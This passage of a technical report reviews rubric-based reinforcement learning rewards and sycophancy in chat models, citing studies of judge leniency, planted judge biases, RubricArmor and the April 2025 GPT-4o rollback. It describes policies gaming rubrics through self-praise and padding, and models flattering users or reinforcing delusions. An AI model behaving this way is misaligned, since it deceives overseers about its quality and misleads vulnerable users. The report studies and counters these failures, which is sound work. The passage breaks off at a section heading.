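Suppose a user wants comments on a café plan whose budget leaves out rent. The table shows a possible rubric and a judge's marks for one answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that the budget leaves out rent | 5 | Yes |
| Suggests a way to cover the missing cost | 3 | Yes |
| Says which step to take first | 2 | No |
| Praises the plan without giving a reason | −4 | Yes |

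The most common score adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. This answer gets (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 0.4. Without the unearned praise it would get 0.8.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses this formula and raises any negative result to 0, so an answer that meets none of the first three criteria scores 0 whether or not it flatters the user. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prevents this problem by awarding points for each fault that the answer avoids and dividing the total by the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs. The café answer then gets 8/14 (0.57), and would get 12/14 (0.86) without the praise.

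Standard GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt, so the two formulas give the same training signal unless the first formula has raised a negative score to 0. In PPO, switching from a reward model to a rubric score can shrink the range of scores from several points to at most one. This strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward unless the team also lowers β.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a judge that reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric in one call. For each criterion, it returns a short explanation and a yes or no. A judge can easily misgrade negative criteria, because "yes" means the fault is present, so the instructions include examples to prevent this. Alternatively, a rubric can phrase these criteria positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and give them positive weights.

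### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

Training against written rules came before rubrics for individual prompts. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, applied one fixed list of principles to every prompt. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) made the rules more specific. For a request that the assistant should refuse, one example rule gives 7 points to a short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. It subtracts a point for each unwanted feature, such as judgemental language, and gives the lowest score to an answer with forbidden content. The method fits a small reward function to true-or-false statements about the answer and combines it with a reward model trained for helpfulness, so a team can keep its existing reward model.

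*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a separate checklist for each instruction. Each criterion is meant to be objective and cover only one aspect, because giving undeserved credit often does more harm in reinforcement learning than withholding deserved credit.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians.

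| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, a rubric alone raised it by 8.1, and the two together raised it by 12. A team with good reference answers but no rubrics can therefore get about two thirds of the combined benefit by showing the judge those answers. In a related experiment, a generic rubric applied to every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

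These gains may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the main comparison. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading errors would score better than it should. In that comparison, rubrics improved on a plain judge score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where a judge's leniency can have little effect. The baselines were all judge scores, so the experiment doesn't show how rubrics compare with a good conventional reward model.

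Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, with no weighted sum. This did slightly better overall, but it makes the reason for a score harder to see.

### Judges that give credit too easily

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues examined how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, separately on 12,519 medical prompts (for about 475 steps) and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject they ran training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers separately and had no influence on training.

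Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the newly awarded credit was undeserved. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score from the training judge kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score held through the end of the run. The undeserved share also rose by about 25 points with larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

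The undeserved credit fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim. Both judges made the three kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes.

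A small team could avoid much of this trouble by testing judges before training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel's majority verdict on about 90% of criteria and gave undeserved credit on 5% to 6%, almost as good as the model six times its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave undeserved credit on 31% to 37%, so a larger judge isn't necessarily better. The panel is also made up of models, but its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

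The same study offers a stopping signal that doesn't need a strong judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the rubric in its system prompt, and the training code compares each answer's per-token log-probability with and without the rubric in the prompt. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training score gave no warning with the weaker judge.

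### When every mark is right and the answer is worse

A more accurate judge can't correct for a rubric that rewards the wrong things. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

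Mahmoud and colleagues point to how the criteria were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to correctness and things to avoid. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. The uneven weighting is understandable, because it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than the many ways it can be bloated or subtly false.

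*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to the criteria. In the café example, an answer that misses the rent problem but meets the two smaller criteria scores 0.5, the same as one that only spots the rent problem. If the important criterion is hard to meet and the others are easy, training will favour the easy ones.

To test this, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on medical rubrics for 300 steps and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, like those rewarded in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right.

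| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups where every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, since shortening answers by 42% barely raised it. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

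Changing how the marks combine helped much more. ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, and a group counts only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its credit. Asking the judge for one overall score is the easiest change to try first, and it did as well as ProRubric in medicine, consistent with the earlier result from Gunjal and colleagues. It worked less well in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

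No version matched the untrained model's appropriateness, although the untrained model gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed criteria. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

Their most useful test for a small team requires no training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A team that gets numbers like these should fix its rubric before starting a training run.

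### Planting a bias to watch training find it

With an ordinary judge, nobody can be sure which of its preferences a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted preferences of their own. They describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + joint bias + noise

The joint bias combines all of the judge's undeserved preferences, including those for verbosity, sycophancy and self-certification (claims in an answer about its own quality). In real training, these preferences are hard to separate. In this study, published in June 2026, one judge scored the answer against the rubric and another added 0.5 points if it found a chosen feature. The difference between the scores with and without the bonus showed exactly how much the policy was exploiting that feature.

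The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. The policy learned to exploit the preference in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which the exploitation became clear and the final score on a test of the same skill.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Step | Test score | Test score without the planted preference |
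|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to the first 60 steps, when training reinforces features that often appear in answers that are good anyway, so the policy finds the bonus for them early. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers at first, so training did little to reinforce it. If this explanation is right, agreement with the user should appear early, because users are often right and good answers often agree with them. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues list sycophancy as a judge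 bias but did not plant it.

A short pilot run or a general benchmark could miss a problem that starts at step 460. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to varied prompts, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, versus 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted preference.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs by comparing answers from early and late in the run. It has access only to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores. Its best version located all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A person can make the same comparison by reading twenty answers from an early checkpoint next to twenty from a late one.

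Self-certification also appears without anyone planting it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) fine-tuned a policy on a teacher model's answers, which were written to satisfy science rubrics, and then trained it with rubric rewards. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for phrases that referred to the rubric or vouched for the answer's correctness, structure or length. When the same judge regraded those answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

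These claims accounted for more than half of the apparent score. A policy prepared by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects the policy's own attempts, had only 1.7% of its answers flagged, and its score hardly changed. Any team can use the same regrading instruction as a check.

### Criteria aimed at known tricks

One fix is to add a criterion against each trick that policies use to score well. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports that early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. It also reports that an earlier project dealt with a similar problem by adding three hand-picked instructions to its reward model. RIFL, another training method, adds the same negative criteria to every rubric to guard against known failures, but someone has to write those criteria.

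Rubric criteria that penalize specific failures have shown little measured benefit so far. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that a language model writing criteria in advance can't predict how a policy will go wrong. ProRubric's failure clauses raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Criteria based on reward exploits that a team has seen in its own policy's answers should work better, but none of these studies isolates their effect.

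### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a rubric's criteria unchanged but removes a random share of them from the reward at each training step. The method scores all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra grading and changes only about one line of the reward function.

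A policy can't rely on any single criterion if that criterion is often dropped from grading. Suppose two answers each beat the group average by 10 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and only 1.6 for the second. The answer that is better on many criteria therefore gives a much steadier signal. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved the mechanism.

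Results reported in August 2026 cover three sizes of Qwen3, trained for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers on tests not used in training. The table shows the average score it gave between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Medicine: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
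| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. When 60% were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy did slightly worse than with the full rubric, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Each condition had only one run, so it is uncertain whether 30% or 50% is better.

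Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. On science, the largest policy's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. The full-rubric run peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run, so a team that can detect the peak with a stronger judge should stop training there. Dropout mainly helps teams that check rarely or stop late.

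Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all ask for clear organization, dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes all three in only about one step in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score to 27.0, below the ordinary run, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria that the policy was already learning to game.

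### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that looks for loopholes in a rubric in advance. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, and the revised one catches the error.

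RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics straight from a language model. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible loopholes instead of writing real answers. The average number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria, not longer lists.

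They then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by less than a point. The evidence that it prevents reward hacking is indirect, because they didn't track a stronger judge's score over a long training run. A rubric that resists seven rounds of attack may still fail after several hundred steps of training.

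Two other methods from October adjust the reward during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the policy's errors. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) balances the parts of a rubric so that a rising total can't obscure problems in some of them. Both are too new for a small team to depend on.

### Where length bias and flattery go

Rubrics don't remove length bias. Some of it comes from the judge and some from the criteria. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker judge and 2.8 times with the stronger one. Science answers grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times, respectively. The stronger judge reduced the growth, but a rubric that mostly rewards content still rewards the policy for adding more of it.

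Better criteria only partly address length bias. Training on RubricArmor's rubrics raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's win rate on AlpacaEval, a public chat benchmark, by 11.9 points, or 4.7 points after a statistical correction for length. The 3-billion-parameter model kept its whole gain after the same correction, so the share that comes from length varies a lot between policies. A team that wants short answers still needs a criterion for brevity or a separate length penalty.

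There is much less evidence on flattery, and none of these studies reports how often the trained policy flatters users or endorses their mistakes. A rubric with a −4 criterion for unearned praise lowers the reward for flattery only when the judge detects it. If the judge misses half the cases, the average penalty in the café example drops from 0.4 points to 0.2. Judges may also favor flattering answers, as three commercial models did in the earlier test by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Those models were giving an overall preference, and a yes-or-no question about a stated fact leaves less room for this bias. The bias is therefore likely to increase when a rubric relies more on the judge's overall impression.

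Criteria hold up best when they name a particular claim or piece of reasoning that the answer must contain. In the editing test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, mentioning an item without explaining it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science cases, a domain where criteria asked for things like a derivation from a stated principle. Many medical criteria asked only for a mention, and there the same edit raised the reward considerably. General criteria such as "well organized" are also weak, because they appear in many rubrics and one template can satisfy them everywhere.

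The evidence on compound criteria seems to conflict. Judges often give credit when only half of a two-part criterion is met, but requiring several criteria to be met at once makes the reward harder to game. A team could have the judge mark each part separately and have code check that all of them are met. This is easy to build, but the studies above didn't test it.

When a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a judge can check the criterion "states that the capital is Canberra, not Sydney" against the text, whereas "responds honestly to the user's mistake" requires the judge to decide what counts as honest. The matching rubric for a user who already has the capital right should reward confirming the answer. Otherwise, the policy may learn that correcting users is always rewarded.

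## What deployed assistants show about sycophancy fixes

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the mix of rewards it used to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then trained its next model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. Laboratory measures of sycophancy mostly come from small models and a few hundred prompts, whereas these changes reached hundreds of millions of people. But neither was a controlled experiment, so it is hard to say how much any single change achieved.

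### How the April 2025 update went wrong

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

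The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

The exponential formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.2 points above agreeing answers, while user ratings score agreeing answers 0.8 points above corrections. The starting policy agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, β is 0.1, and the weights on the two signals sum to 1.

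| Weight on user ratings | Reward gap in favour of agreeing | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 5% |
| 15% | −0.05 | 21% |
| 30% | +0.10 | 54% |
| 45% | +0.25 | 84% |

Suppose a team makes two changes that each move 15% of the weight to user ratings. Tested separately, each leaves the policy less sycophantic than before training (21% instead of 30%), but together they leave it much more sycophantic. OpenAI gives no weights in either of its accounts, so nobody outside the company can tell how small the real change was.

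### What the tests before release missed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked fine, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

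The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning better ratings. A team that adds user feedback to its reward needs some other measure to judge the result.

A New York Times investigation puts more of the blame on commercial priorities. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one version won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritise engagement.

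The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, to limit the damage quickly, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which one did the most harm. The Times reported that the restored version also had sycophancy problems.

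In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later post-mortem, it also committed to letting problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment checks. A small team can adopt both measures without changing its training code.

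### A sycophancy score in GPT-5's reward

OpenAI changed the reward itself for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, and made that score a reward signal in training. This works like an agreement penalty, although OpenAI doesn't say how it defined the score, what assigned it or how much weight it had.

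The card compares two GPT-5 models with the most recent GPT-4o, the version after the rollback. One GPT-5 model is the fast model that answers most questions, and the other is a slower reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score, fast model | 0.145 | 0.052 | −64% |
| Offline score, reasoning model | 0.145 | 0.040 | −72% |
| Live traffic, fast model, free users | – | – | −69% |
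| Live traffic, fast model, paid users | – | – | −75% |

The live figures are preliminary and come from random samples of answers in early A/B tests. They are still encouraging because they are close to the offline results and cover whatever users asked.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also produced these results. If it did, some of the fall could come from flattery that the grader misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls replacing obnoxious flattery with subtler flattery a large improvement for now, but warns that the subtler kind is more dangerous because users don't notice it. The card also doesn't report how often GPT-5 agrees with users who are right, so readers can't rule out overcorrection.

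In October 2026, Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal report, repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. This is probably not a new measurement. UNN's *Artificial intelligence is beginning to argue with humans*, from the same month, reports that sycophancy fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. OpenAI published these same figures in August 2025.

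Later figures on a related problem show that the size of a reported improvement depends on how it is measured. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and said the update had produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. Platformer reported a smaller fall of 39% to 52% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI's own panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so experts could still dispute responses that one grader had scored as perfect.

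### The Science study of eleven models

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than people did.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models affirmed the user at a rate 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they affirmed the action 47% of the time.

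The headline figure appears to be an average difference in percentage points, since the differences of 48, 51 and 47 points average about 49. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the researchers selected them in a way that makes people's rate 0%. The rates leave out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action, which left the typical model with only 885 answers to the advice requests. When the researchers repeated the analysis with those answers included, the models still affirmed users much more often than people did.

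The study appeared in March 2026, but its models were tested between March and August 2025, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint. They were GPT-5, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. The average therefore can't show whether later fixes have worked. WTOP reports that all 11 systems, including GPT-5, were sycophantic to some degree, so a sycophancy score in the reward evidently didn't remove this kind of affirmation completely.

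Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how sycophantic answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a conflict, and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got sycophantic answers with those who didn't.

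| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these outcomes. This suggests that a penalty should target the endorsement itself rather than friendly wording. A reward that penalized only warm language could produce an assistant that endorses bad decisions in a neutral voice.

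The effects probably overstate what a realistic fix would achieve. In the live chat, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares an assistant that always takes the user's side with one that always condemns them, and a well-trained assistant should do neither.

### Newer models compared with GPT-4o

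Independent tests of newer models have focused on delusions, where agreement can do serious harm. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the same conversation with a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The models answered test prompts after 0, 50 or all 116 turns of the conversation, and human raters coded the answers.

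GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 were low-risk, while GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were high-risk. With more context, the high-risk models tended to get worse, while the low-risk models intervened more strongly. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Instant supports OpenAI's claim that its models have improved since GPT-4o. The test used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which shows that the problem wasn't limited to the April 2025 update.

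The researchers created the conversation by role-playing with GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after OpenAI published the falls of 69% and 75%. By the end, the model had adopted the name "Anima", claimed to be conscious and was helping the user log evidence for the simulation. The researchers deliberately steered this single conversation, but it shows that a model can do well on random samples of ordinary traffic and still fail badly over a long exchange. OpenAI's later mental health work may have contributed as much to GPT-5.2's better result as the original sycophancy reward did.

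*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers replayed 589 conversation histories to newer models and to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Every model's new replies were less sycophantic than the originals, including GPT-4o's. One reason is that the researchers had selected conversations that went badly, so an average reply from the same model looks better by comparison. Without rerunning GPT-4o, they could have mistaken this effect for progress.

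Some sycophantic and delusional behaviour became rarer in larger and newer models, but newer models weren't better in every category. GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when the context was longer. Raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found mixed behaviour in GPT-5, and one noted that it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

Teams that build on open models may not get these improvements. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5, and every open-source model was significantly worse. When open-source models validated a deluded user's feelings, they also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm 73% to 81% of the time. In matched conversations with users who were distressed but not deluded, the rate was 28% to 38%. Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more clinically than GPT-5.5 but was also more dismissive, a problem that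 a test for sycophancy alone would miss.

A much simpler test is to state opposite opinions in separate conversations. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* (September 2026), a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then in a new chat that social media had made them lonelier. ChatGPT partly disagreed with the first claim and replied "Broadly, yes" to the second. One pair proves little because the second claim may be better supported, but a few hundred pairs would show whether a model's position changes with the user's.

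### Why one adjustment rarely gets the credit

OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score. It compares complete systems, and a new system usually differs from the old one in base model, data, reward and system prompt. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

In the open models that Yang and colleagues followed, supervised fine-tuning changed sycophancy more than preference training did, so the data alone could have a large effect. But going along with a user's framing of a problem was already common in most of the base models and changed little afterwards.

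The same kind of reinforcement learning can also have different effects with a different reward model. Sharma and colleagues repeated their Claude 2 analysis on an older 52-billion-parameter assistant with its own preference model. Feedback and answer sycophancy rose, but mimicry, which had risen in Claude 2, showed no clear trend. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory of amplification.

The same model can behave differently in a product. Moore and colleagues list system prompts, memory from earlier conversations and different model versions as possible reasons the original chats were worse than their rerun of GPT-4o. They conclude that tests like theirs may underestimate the problem in some real chatbots.

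A small team can get cleaner evidence about its own model than outsiders can get about ChatGPT. Starting from the same checkpoint each time, it can train once with all its planned changes and then once more for each change, leaving out only that one. Three changes take four runs, all with the same prompts and sycophancy test. If sycophancy drops sharply when the team leaves out user ratings, the ratings are at least part of the cause, even if they looked harmless when tested alone.

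### Do users want to be flattered?

There is good evidence that a less sycophantic assistant may lose users. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that, according to former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, developers deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

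OpenAI has faced the same pressure. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o, but users protested and within days the company agreed to keep the older model for paying customers (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then made GPT-5's tone warmer because users found it too formal, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier*. The Times investigation reports that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition that October, and that the company was concerned GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally.

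But the April update also shows how quickly a preference for flattery can reverse. Users liked the model in A/B tests, but a public backlash followed within days of the full release. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may stop liking flattery once they recognise it, as they would with an insincere friend, although they did not test this. Their participants judged the chatbot after one conversation, before they could see how its advice worked out.

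The measured preference is also fairly small. Participants in the live chat rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a chatbot that condemned whatever they had done. The gap would probably be smaller for an assistant that agreed when users were right and explained its objections when they were wrong. Such an assistant could also stay warm, since a neutral tone did not reduce the harm from sycophancy. OpenAI tried this in August 2025 with an update meant to make GPT-5 friendlier without making it more sycophantic.

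Usage figures don't suggest that reducing sycophancy was commercially disastrous. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback and more than 900 million by 2026, though much else about the product changed in between. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time OpenAI decided to retire it. That figure understates demand, because only paying users could select the model and they had to do so from a submenu for each new chat. Sycophancy has commercial costs too. Digital Trends cites at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

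The most useful evidence would be user return rates from a trial that varied only sycophancy. OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5 could have shown whether users came back less often, but the system card reports only the change in sycophancy, and GPT-5 also differed from the comparison model in many other ways. A small team with its own users could ask some of them to rate the same advice twice, once on the day they receive it and again a few weeks later, and check whether the flattering answers still get higher ratings.

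## Compute and engineering time for each change

Changing the KL coefficient means editing one number in a configuration file, but finding a good value can take several complete training runs. Every adjustment takes compute and engineering time, which may go to extra computation at each training step, one-off work such as labelling data or retraining a reward model, and an evaluation to show whether the change helped. Papers often report some of the compute but almost never the time spent writing code.

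Dollar estimates for GPU time below assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an A100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia.

### Counting operations in a training step

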